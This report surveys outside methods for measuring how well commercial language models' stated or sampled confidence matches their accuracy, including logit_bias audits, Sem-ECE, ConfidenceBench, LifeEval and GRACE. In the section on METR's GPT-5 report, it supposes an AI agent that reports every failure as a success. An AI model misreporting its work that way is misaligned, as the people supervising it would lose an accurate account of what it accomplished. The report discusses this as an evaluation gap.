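Anthropic's run of AA-Omniscience on Claude Opus 5 is a developer-run evaluation, because Anthropic ran the test, chose the settings and decided to publish the result. However, Artificial Analysis wrote the questions, so Anthropic could not tailor them to its model. The evaluation is also more useful than a test on private questions, because anyone with an API account can repeat it on the public part of the question set.

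Academic researchers control the design of their studies and decide whether to publish, but their figures often still depend on developers' choices. They often use SimpleQA, whose questions OpenAI chose partly because its own models got them wrong, and they often use a commercial model as the grader.

### Which companies return token probabilities

The GPT-4 report and Kadavath et al. both relied on token probabilities. APIs that return these probabilities give them as "logprobs", their natural logarithms. A related setting, logit_bias, lets the user make a chosen token more or less likely to appear by adding a number to its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

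OpenAI's older chat models, such as GPT-4o, return token probabilities, but its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally don't. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who lost token probabilities when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini asks for another way to score confidence.

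As a partial exception, a developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* getting token probabilities from both models by setting the reasoning effort to "none". The probabilities came back empty when the developer also required the answer to follow a fixed data format, which programs that sort documents into categories often need. The exception may not extend to GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch off that model's reasoning.

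Google announced token probabilities for Gemini models on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 and recommended them for classification, among other uses. It has since withdrawn them from newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that previously working requests to two Gemini 3 previews began to fail with an error. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug and was told that the models were working as intended and that the 3.X series no longer returns log probabilities. It is less clear whether older models still return them. J_Kvt still got token probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in the other thread reported that they had stopped for 2.5 as well.

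xAI gives the clearest account. According to xAI's *Chat Completions*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, logit_bias is unsupported, and models from Grok 4.20 onwards don't return token probabilities. If a program asks one of these models for them, the API ignores the request without an error message, so a tester who doesn't check the output may not notice that the data are missing. Anthropic's API for Claude offers neither setting.

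| Company | Token probabilities | logit_bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes for older chat models such as GPT-4o; no for reasoning models, though a user got them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning off | Only for models that don't reason |
| Anthropic | No | No |
| Google | No for Gemini 3 models; conflicting user reports for Gemini 2.5 | No |
| xAI | No for Grok 4.20 and newer | No |

The evidence for OpenAI and Google comes largely from users' posts, which may be out of date or apply to only one of a company's services. But all of this evidence indicates that outsiders can't repeat the GPT-4 report's kind of measurement on most of the newest models, even for the finished assistants the companies sell.

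### The single-query audit

A tester can estimate a model's calibration even when its API hides probabilities, as long as the API still accepts logit_bias. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with one query per question.

The tester turns each question into a statement and asks the model to reply with a single letter, for example A for true and B for false. The model computes a logit for each letter. If only those two replies are possible, the hidden probability of "true" depends on the difference between the two logits:

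$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

The API must also use greedy decoding, which means that the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. Without any bias, the model then answers A whenever the probability of "true" is at least 50%. To find out whether the probability is at least some other threshold $t$, the tester adds this bias to the logit of A:

$$b = -\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

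For a threshold of 80%, the bias is −ln 4, or about −1.39. If the hidden probability is 90%, the logit of A starts 2.20 above that of B and is still 0.81 above it after the bias, so the model answers A. If the hidden probability is 70%, the logit of A starts only 0.85 above that of B and ends up 0.54 below it, so the model answers B. The tester can therefore tell from the letter which side of 80% the probability is on. To keep the model from replying with anything else, the tester also adds 50 to the logits of both letters, which puts them far above all other tokens without changing the difference between them.

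A tester could find each probability almost exactly by repeating the query with different thresholds, halving the possible range each time. Plaud and colleagues cite earlier work that used logit_bias in this way to recover hidden logits. (Other work they cite used repeated queries to build approximate copies of models, which gives companies a commercial reason to restrict what their APIs return.) But several queries per question make a large test expensive, and the tester doesn't need the exact probability of each answer because calibration is measured over many answers.

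Plaud and colleagues instead split the questions at random into groups and use one threshold per group. Suppose one group of 1,000 questions gets a threshold of 80%. The model answers A to 400 of them, and 320 of those statements are true. Another group of 1,000 gets a threshold of 90%. The model answers A to 250 of them, and 215 of those statements are true. Since the groups are random samples of the same questions, subtracting the second group's counts from the first's gives an estimate for the bin between the two thresholds. About 150 in every 1,000 statements fall in that bin, and about 105 of those are true, or 70%. The model's probabilities in the bin average about 85% (the midpoint), so it is overconfident by about 15 points. The bin holds 15% of the questions, so it adds 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.02, to the calibration error. Adding up the contributions from all the bins gives an estimate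 of the total error.

The Brier score works similarly, but the tester draws a new random threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 for every question. If the statement is true but the model's probability is below $t$, the question scores $2(1-t)$. If the statement is false and the probability is at or above $t$, the question scores $2t$. All other cases score zero. The average of these scores over all possible thresholds is exactly the ordinary Brier score.

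#### What the saving costs

Each reply contains much less information than a probability, so the estimates are noisier. The extra noise is small for the Brier score. With $N$ questions, it adds at most $1/(3N)$ to the variance of the estimate, so its standard deviation is at most 0.018 with 1,000 questions. The effect is larger for calibration error, where the theoretical bound on the mean squared error shrinks as $N^{-2/5}$, compared with $N^{-2/3}$ when the tester can see the probabilities. If the actual mean squared error shrinks at these rates, cutting it to a tenth takes about 316 times as many questions with the audit, compared with about 32 times as many with full access.

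The method has been tried only on open-weight models. Plaud and colleagues imitated a closed API with four of them, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 3,270 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark and 56,168 true-or-false statements made from MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They ran the actual bias mechanism on 4,000 queries, and the reply matched the hidden probability every time. For the rest of the experiment, they computed the replies from probabilities they already had, which should give the same results with less computation.

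With one query per question, the audit estimated calibration error more accurately than either stated confidence or a single random sample in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, judged against the error computed from full probabilities. Both exceptions involved the Qwen model, whose probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1. Recovering the logits by repeated queries needed about four or five queries per question to match the audit. When the same kind of one-query data was used for recalibration, a temperature adjustment fitted on 1,024 questions achieved over 98% of the improvement that full probabilities would have allowed.

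#### Why few commercial models allow it

An earlier version of the paper, *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias* (2026), presents the method as a way to audit any language model whose API has a logit_bias setting. Among the four companies in the table, only OpenAI's non-reasoning models have this setting. The method can't be used on the newest models from any of the four unless the companies restore it.

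The audit also works only for classification with two possible answers. A tester can break a four-option question into four true-or-false statements, as Plaud and colleagues did with MMLU, but an open question has no fixed list of answers to apply a bias to. Even for classification, the audit measures a model that must immediately reply with a single letter. Its calibration may differ when a customer lets it explain its answer first.

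The choice of letter can also affect the result. When Plaud and colleagues swapped the meanings of A and B, the probability of the same answer moved by an average of 23 percentage points for the Mistral model and 20 for Llama. They assigned the letters at random so that any preference for one letter would average out over the whole test, but it doesn't average out for a single question. A good overall result would therefore not make the probability behind any one reply reliable.

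### Fifty answers to every question

Outsiders can measure answer agreement without special settings. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test five commercial models on open-ended questions. The method is called Sem-ECE, short for semantic-sampling expected calibration error.

The researchers collect up to 50 answers from the model for each question, and a second model groups them by meaning. They take the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the model's confidence. They then grade each answer against a reference and compute the ECE over ten bins.

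The simple version of this score is slightly too high. If a model has a 50% chance of giving each of two answers, one of them will usually come up more than 25 times in 50 samples by luck, so the more common answer will hold about 56% of the samples on average. Wang and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bid tends to be an overestimate. Their alternative picks the most common answer in 25 of the samples, measures its share in the other 25, and averages over ten random splits. In the example, this gives the correct average confidence of 50%.

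The second version has a smaller bias in the other direction. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the first half of the samples will sometimes pick the less common answer, and the confidence will then be nearer 45%. Wang and colleagues show that, for some moderately uncertain questions, the split version gives the lower calibration error but is further from the value that unlimited sampling would give. This hardly affects their overall results, because the two versions differ by at most 0.02 on each whole benchmark.

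#### Results for five commercial models

The tested models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.20, and Mistral Large. The three benchmarks were SimpleQA, *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) and PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things. Each cell shows the ECE of stated confidence, then the ECE of answer agreement in the split version, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

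| Model | SimpleQA | HLE | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 / 0.18 (33.6%) | 0.68 / 0.45 (10.1%) | 0.38 / 0.26 (39.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.20 / 0.35 (48.2%) | 0.46 / 0.44 (20.5%) | 0.28 / 0.39 (50.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 / 0.17 (60.9%) | 0.79 / 0.52 (15.1%) | 0.46 / 0.31 (50.8%) |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 0.61 / 0.35 (22.9%) | 0.73 / 0.58 (6.9%) | 0.43 / 0.30 (40.9%) |
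| Mistral Large | 0.60 / 0.51 (26.0%) | 0.81 / 0.67 (5.3%) | 0.47 / 0.47 (38.9%) |

None of the models is well calibrated on these questions by either signal, since the lowest error in the table is 0.17. Agreement has the lower error in 12 of the 15 cases. One of the other three, Mistral Large on PopQA, is nearly a tie (0.472 against 0.474).

Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception. On SimpleQA and PopQA, its stated confidence was much better calibrated than its agreement. The model tended to repeat the same answer whether or not it was right. On SimpleQA, its average agreement was about 0.84, while its accuracy was 0.48. That difference almost exactly equals agreement's calibration error under the simple version of the score, so the model must have been overconfident in nearly every bin. Its stated confidence was more cautious, but its calibration error of 0.20 is still large.

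Wang and colleagues write that Sem-ECE "outperforms verbalized confidence", meaning that it usually gives a lower calibration error. That is a fair comparison of two signals a user might rely on. It doesn't show that Sem-ECE measures a model's calibration more accurately, because the two errors are for different signals. If a model writes "95% sure" next to answers that are right a third of the time, a high error for its verbalized confidence is correct.

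Wang and colleagues also recorded a model's confidence as 100% when they couldn't find a confidence figure in its reply. Most answers to hard questions are wrong, so this will usually raise the measured error of stated confidence. The effect could be negligible or important, depending on how often each model left the figure out.

Comparisons between companies need even more care. Opus 4.6 has results for only 499 PopQA questions, while the other models have about 2,000 each. On HLE, it has results for 1,486 questions, while the others have more than 2,000. If the missing questions were unusually easy or hard, the scores are not comparable. The results also don't show the best that Google or xAI had to offer, because Flash-Lite is a small, cheap Gemini model and the Grok model ran without reasoning.

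The Mistral result will also be difficult to repeat, because the researchers requested "mistral-large-latest", which points to a new model whenever Mistral updates it. The Grok version has a fixed date in its name. The method is also expensive. Taking 50 samples for each of the roughly 4,300 SimpleQA questions produces more than 200,000 answers per model, and the judge adds to the cost.

#### A judge that is also a contestant

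GPT-5.4 judged which answers belonged in the same group, and it was also one of the five models under test. This grouping determines the confidence score. If 30 of the 50 samples read "the Treaty of Paris" and 10 read "the 1783 Paris treaty", the confidence is 0.80 when the judge groups them together and 0.60 when it separates them. A judge can wrongly separate answers like these, or wrongly merge two dates that are one year apart.

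If these mistakes were equally common for every model, they would distort the overall level of the results but not the ranking. They may not be equally common here, because the judge, GPT-5.4, is also one of the models being tested. It may sort answers in its own phrasing more easily, or treat an answer as reasonable because it has the same misconception. GPT-5.4 has the lowest or second-lowest agreement error on all three benchmarks. Either favourable judging or better calibration could produce this result, and the table doesn't provide enough information to distinguish between them.

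The risk is greater if a model also decides which answers are right. The grading model may accept a wrong answer because it would make the same error, and confident errors then look like well-founded confidence. A reference answer limits the problem for short factual questions, where the grader mostly has to compare two names or dates, but it helps less when the answer is a paragraph. Researchers can check for bias by having people grade a random sample and by repeating the analysis with a grading model from another company. If the results change much, the calibration figures depend on the grader as well as the model being tested.

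Despite these weaknesses, this study comes close to an independent evaluation. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Dartmouth College designed it, chose the models and published results that make none of the companies look good. OpenAI's influence comes from the SimpleQA questions and the judge, and other researchers could replace both without anyone's permission.

### Testers with early access

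A few organisations get access to models before the public does. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. They could in principle ask for token probabilities or for versions of a model that customers never see. Their published work has mostly examined whether a model can cause serious harm rather than how well calibrated it is.

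AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Their joint report covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December 2024. Both give the models' success rates on tasks, but neither measures calibration.

METR tested GPT-5 before its release and published a report in August 2025. The report's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It measures only success, so an agent that admits its failures gets the same time horizon as one that reports every failure as a success, although the first would be much easier to supervise.

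The GPT-5 report also shows how early access can limit an evaluator's independence. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning text and answered questions about its training. METR designed and graded its own tests, but as a condition of access to this sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Wang and colleagues, who had only ordinary API access, did not need OpenAI's approval.

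### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate these models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and in many cases to let independent outside evaluators test them.

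The chapter lists a tendency to hallucinate and a lack of reliable performance among the traits developers should consider when they look for such risks. A developer could reasonably respond with a calibration test, but the Code does not require one and leaves the choice of measure largely to the developer, as long as the evaluation is rigorous.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It mainly addresses catastrophic harm and does not require developers to measure calibration.

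## Outside tests of the confidence that models state

Even without a legal requirement, outsiders can cheaply test any commercial model by asking it to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on thousands of questions for about $1,500, more than 60% of which went on hardware for two open models.

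### Two hundred private questions

ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, consists of 200 multiple-choice questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep private to keep them out of training data. The first author wrote them all without help from a language model, 50 in each of four categories. In the spatial questions, the model has to work out where things end up, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom after someone turns the mug over onto a table. The mathematics questions need several exact steps, so a single rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. The word-lookup questions test recall of a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The researchers call the last category unknowable, because nobody could answer without having seen a particular thing at a particular time. One question is about the colour of a kiosk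 on a Madrid street corner on April 1, 2026.

The model replies with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. The researchers count 15 models, although three of these are GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort. They asked each model every question three times. They scored refusals and unreadable replies as random answers with 25% confidence, because leaving out refusals would unfairly favor models that refuse the hardest questions.

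The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracy figures, is the Brier score the model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
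| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 |
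| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie for the best score among the models. Gemini was right more often, but Claude's confidence was somewhat closer to its accuracy. Claude's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better, which is why its score is so far below its constant-confidence figure.

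Five models have Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the baseline for random guessing at 25% confidence. A random guesser can score fairly well by stating low confidence because it is wrong three times out of four. A model that is right two thirds of the time has less predictable results, so it can score worse even when its stated confidence is informative. Claude Opus 4.1 scores 0.191, but it would have scored 0.220 by stating 67% every time, so its confidence did carry useful information. Three models score worse than they would have by stating their overall accuracy every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro does so by only 0.001, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does so by a clear margin. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether the answer was right. A user would have done better to ignore them and assume that every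 answer had a 55% chance of being right.

#### Reasoning effort and size

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that reasoning effort and model size both predict calibration. The evidence on effort comes from GPT-5, whose Brier score fell from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. High effort gave 0.121, a difference from standard that is smaller than the variation between runs. So some reasoning seems to help, but there is no sign here that more than the standard amount helps further.

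The evidence that larger models are better calibrated is weaker. In every generation tested, the larger model had the lower Brier score, but larger models also tend to be right more often, which lowers the score by itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had a worse ECE than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.141 against 0.110), and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models did not always do better either. Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models in the test, has by far the highest calibration error.

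#### Questions nobody can answer

On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more than a quarter of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider such underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses. It may be weak evidence of how well the models judge their own knowledge, because the prompt told them to write 25 for a random guess, and a model that followed this instruction literally would produce the same result. The four options may also differ in plausibility (some colours are more common than others for a kiosk), and a model that picks the most plausible one will beat chance without knowing the answer.

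Refusals make it harder to compare models on the word-lookup questions. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models declined many of these, mostly because they would not reproduce text from copyrighted books. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions, while the Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused. The scores in this category therefore reflect how each company handles copyright as well as how closely its models' stated confidence matches the accuracy of their recall.

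### Overconfidence on hard questions

The most widely quoted calibration figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam*. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues reported RMS calibration errors above 70% for every model they tested. A model that gets 10% of the questions right and states 85% confidence in every answer would have an error of 75%.

As with SimpleQA, the choice of questions makes models look more overconfident. Before accepting a question, the organisers tested it on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. A later model not used in the selection can get a lower calibration error by answering more questions correctly, even if it states the same confidence as earlier models.

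In September 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reported that most models still had an RMS error above 70% on this exam. The 2026 results from Wang and colleagues use ECE instead, which can't exceed the RMS error when the bins are the same. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 without reasoning and Mistral Large all had an ECE above 0.70 for stated confidence on the exam, so they would probably have done no better than the models of early 2025 on RMS error, the exam's own measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.46, which suggests an improvement, but its RMS error could be considerably higher.

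Other researchers have adopted the exam's metric. *TCSAlgBench* applies it to proofs, where the stated confidence has to match the success rate of a single attempt. That rate is usually lower than the share of problems a model solves at least once in several attempts.

#### The same models on easier questions

Michael and colleagues tested how the gap between stated confidence and accuracy changes with question difficulty. They published their analysis plan in advance and used five existing question sets plus one of their own. Across all six, the models stated an average confidence of 88% in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. These averages combine cases of overconfidence and underconfidence. The next table gives average confidence, then accuracy, for four of the commercial models on logic puzzles from the LSAT (the American law school entrance test), true-or-false trivia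 from BoolQ, science questions from SciQ and reading questions from the SAT (an American college entrance test).

| Model | LSAT logic | BoolQ | SciQ | SAT reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% / 36% | 93% / 85% | 92% / 97% | 79% / 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% / 45% | 92% / 84% | 92% / 97% | 83% / 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% / 97% | 99% / 85% | 95% / 98% | 93% / 99% |
| o3 | 82% / 97% | 83% / 86% | 83% / 98% | 76% / 98% |

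On the two easiest sets, SciQ and SAT reading, all four models were underconfident. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 percentage points. But the same puzzles were easy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and o3 was underconfident on them by 15 points. The difficulty of a question set therefore depends on the model, so it can't be used to correct every model's confidence in the same way. The logic result is also based on only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those that every model answered in a usable form. The remaining puzzles may differ from the ones they dropped.

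Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues point out that it can arise without any general bias towards high or low confidence, as long as confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If accuracy falls from 98% to 50% while confidence falls from 90% to 80%, the same model goes from underconfident by 8 points to overconfident by 30. Also, a model that is right 98% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 2 points, because confidence can't exceed 100%.

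*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result for twelve models on two sets of tasks, Standard and Hard. Every model's stated confidence was higher relative to its accuracy on the Hard set. The GPT model went from 11 points overconfident to 37, Gemini from 10 to 34, and Claude from 2.5 points underconfident to about 20 points overconfident. On the Standard set, the researchers also estimated success from the models' assessments of their own ability, and for the GPT model these estimates were almost exactly right on average. The wording of the request can therefore change how overconfident a model appears.

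#### Confidence in planted answers

For another of their question sets, Michael and colleagues showed each model an answer, told it that it had given this answer earlier, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. About 48% of the answers were deliberate errors. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, while o3's was 54%, close to the true share of right answers. Claude's result fits the earlier finding by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense that models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. But the researchers did not show the same answers without the claim that the model had written them, so the result isn't a clean test of that finding.

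They also compared stated confidence with token probability for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Token probability tended to be higher and usually had a slightly larger calibration error. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, by contrast, stated confidence was higher. The results probably differ because GPT-4o and the Llama models wrote out their reasoning first, which pushes the probability of the final answer close to 1.

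### A test with known probabilities

Most calibration tests need many answers, but Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval so that they could calculate the correct confidence for each question. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model estimates the person's age at death and gives the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

The correct probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess $g$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

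$$P(\text{death within } r \text{ years of } g) = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\, q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who has reached that age dies before the next birthday. Suppose half of people live to 80, and 6% of those who do die at that age. Then the chance of dying at 80 is 0.5 × 0.06, or 3%. A margin of one year covers three ages, so the best possible guess is right only about 9% of the time. A model should therefore state a probability of about 9%.

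The models adjusted their stated confidence in the right direction when the margin changed, but not far enough. With a margin of one year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the true probability for their guesses was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The models had the information they needed to adjust, since the kind of question was the same in both cases and the prompt gave the margin.

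Models varied greatly in how much they adjusted their stated confidence to the difficulty of the question. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises as the best achievable probability of being right falls. A slope of 0 means that confidence tracks difficulty fully, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't respond to difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, had a slope of 0.996 and stated about 80% confidence on average, although its guesses had a 53% chance of being right. The six models that the researchers class as chat models had an average slope of 0.73 and an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.150. The five they class as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17 and an average ECE of 0.037.

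This looks like strong evidence that reasoning improves calibration, but the two groups also differ in size, age and maker. Some models may also have done better because they had memorized the life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in the study, check the written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3, but in almost none from GPT-4o or the Claude models. Knowing the tables is a legitimate way to be well calibrated about lifespans, but it won't help with other subjects.

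The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only answers without such signs. The advantage of the reasoning models is harder to confirm, because only 35 answers remained for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36 for o3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence, with an ECE of 0.037 on 692 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.071 on 483 answers, not much better than the 0.084 of GPT-4o, a chat model.

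One of the four researchers also holds a visiting position at Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE on LifeEval. The researchers disclose this and state that they did the work as university employees. The life tables are public, so others can check the result.

### Comparisons with people

The human baseline in ConfidenceBench is a single volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. The volunteer came just behind the two best models on the Brier score and had the lowest ECE in the table. ffrench-Constant and colleagues take this as a sign that leading models can match or exceed the human baseline on such questions. But one person's results don't show how much people differ, so they can't show how the models compare with people in general.

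*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, in which language models played quiz tournaments against 17 teams of experienced trivia players. Each of the 243 questions consisted of several sentences of clues to the same answer, which became gradually easier. A moderator read the clues aloud, and either side could buzz in to answer at any point. Buzzing early gives a player the first chance at the points, but a wrong answer loses points, so a good player buzzes only when confident enough.

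At their peak, the top quarter of the human teams buzzed in with correct answers at more than twice the rate of the best model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave wrong answers much more often than the people did, and GPT-4 was especially prone to buzzing early, with little information. The models also made some stranger mistakes, such as answering clues about *Philosophical Investigations* with a theorem in number theory or the title of a children's book.

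To check whether these results only meant that the models knew less, Sung and colleagues had fifteen players work through 35 to 40 questions outside the tournament, writing down after every clue a guess and whether they would buzz. On most questions, people who had the right answer would buzz more than half of the time, while models that had it would buzz less than 45% of the time. The models were also typically more likely than people to buzz when their answer was wrong. This suggests that the models were worse at judging when to buzz, even allowing for any difference in knowledge.

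The comparison favours the people in two ways. In the tournament, a model buzzed when its token probability passed a threshold. The researchers had set that threshold using older and easier questions, so it may be responsible for some of the bad buzzes. The question writers also saw GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked, and the researchers encouraged them to write clues that drew confident wrong answers from it, while nobody designed the clues to mislead people in the same way.

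Sung and colleagues collected stated confidence from six models outside the tournament. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was 0.26 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for GPT-4o, better than that of their token probabilities (0.39 and 0.35). For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, stated confidence was far worse than token probability (0.69 against 0.40).

They also propose a score of their own, CalScore, which weights each clue by how people did on it:

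$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t\right)$$

$T$ is the number of clues, $c_t$ is the model's confidence after clue $t$, and $g_t$ is 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. $h_t$ is the share of correct buzzes among all the human teams' buzzes up to that point, and $r$ rescales the average to lie between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake raises the score most at the start, when no person has answered correctly yet and users would be least able to notice the mistake.

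CalScore measures knowledge as well as calibration. A model that answers every question wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its CalScore would be 0.5 if $r$ maps the range from −1 to 1 evenly onto the range from 0 to 1. On that assumption, it would score better than all six real models, whose scores for stated confidence run from 0.588 to 0.881.

### The same confidence for every answer

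A model can also fail by barely varying its confidence. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, gave five short tests to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the tests compare stated confidence with correctness. In the first, the model answers 24 questions and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The score depends on the correlation between confidence and correctness, with 50 points for no correlation and 100 for a perfect one. In the second, the model answers 12 factual questions and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. The score is based on the Brier score, converted so that higher is better, minus up to 30 points if confidence hardly varies.

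Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of all eight models on the first test (88) and the worst on the second (41). On the second test, it stated 100% confidence for eleven answers, including all four marked wrong, and 95% for the twelfth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88 on the second test, averaging about 92% confidence when right and 79% when wrong.

The 47-point gap between Flash's two scores, Oliveira's headline finding, means little because the two scales measure different things and the penalties account for much of the gap. He reports that Flash would score 60 on the second test without the penalties. His published formula gives about 67, since four wrong answers out of twelve, each with a stated confidence of 100%, produce a Brier score of about 0.33. He also notes that two of the four "wrong" answers were right. The automatic grader rejected "Robert B. Laughlin" because the answer key had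 no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" because the key had "Hastings Ismay". If those two answers count as correct, the score without penalties is about 83, not far below Sonnet's 88, which might also rise if someone checked its answers by hand.

The finding that Flash's confidence was nearly flat still holds, because it doesn't depend on the grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model also each gave a single confidence level for all twelve answers. Results from Michael and colleagues support this for the two Gemini models, which both averaged about 99% confidence on BoolQ and were right about 85% of the time. On LifeEval, however, the confidence of both models varied a good deal with the margin. They may be able to adjust their confidence when the prompt makes the difficulty explicit, but not when they have to judge how well they remember a fact.

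Oliveira acknowledges that the work is preliminary. None of the five tests fully met his standard for how closely the human participants' results had to agree, although the one with 12 factual questions came close. He chose the penalty thresholds after seeing the data, and under other plausible thresholds the gap between Flash's scores ranges from 30 to 56 points. The 69 people who took a shorter version were mostly scientists and engineers, and 88% of them used AI daily. He had predicted that people with more education would score higher, but he found no such relationship. In this group, the correlation between confidence and correctness was about 0.2, which Oliveira does not treat as evidence that models judge themselves better than people do.

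### How the results compare

| Study | Models | Questions | Signal | Metric | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | 13 commercial models, with GPT-5 at three reasoning levels | 200 private multiple-choice questions | Stated confidence | Brier score, ECE | Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367 |
| Phan and colleagues | Leading models of early 2025 | 2,500 very hard academic questions | Stated confidence | RMS error | Above 70% for every model |
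| Michael and colleagues | 11 models from 2024 and 2025 | Five existing sets and LifeEval | Stated confidence | Signed gap, ECE | 88% confidence, 79% accuracy; overconfident on hard sets, underconfident on the easiest |
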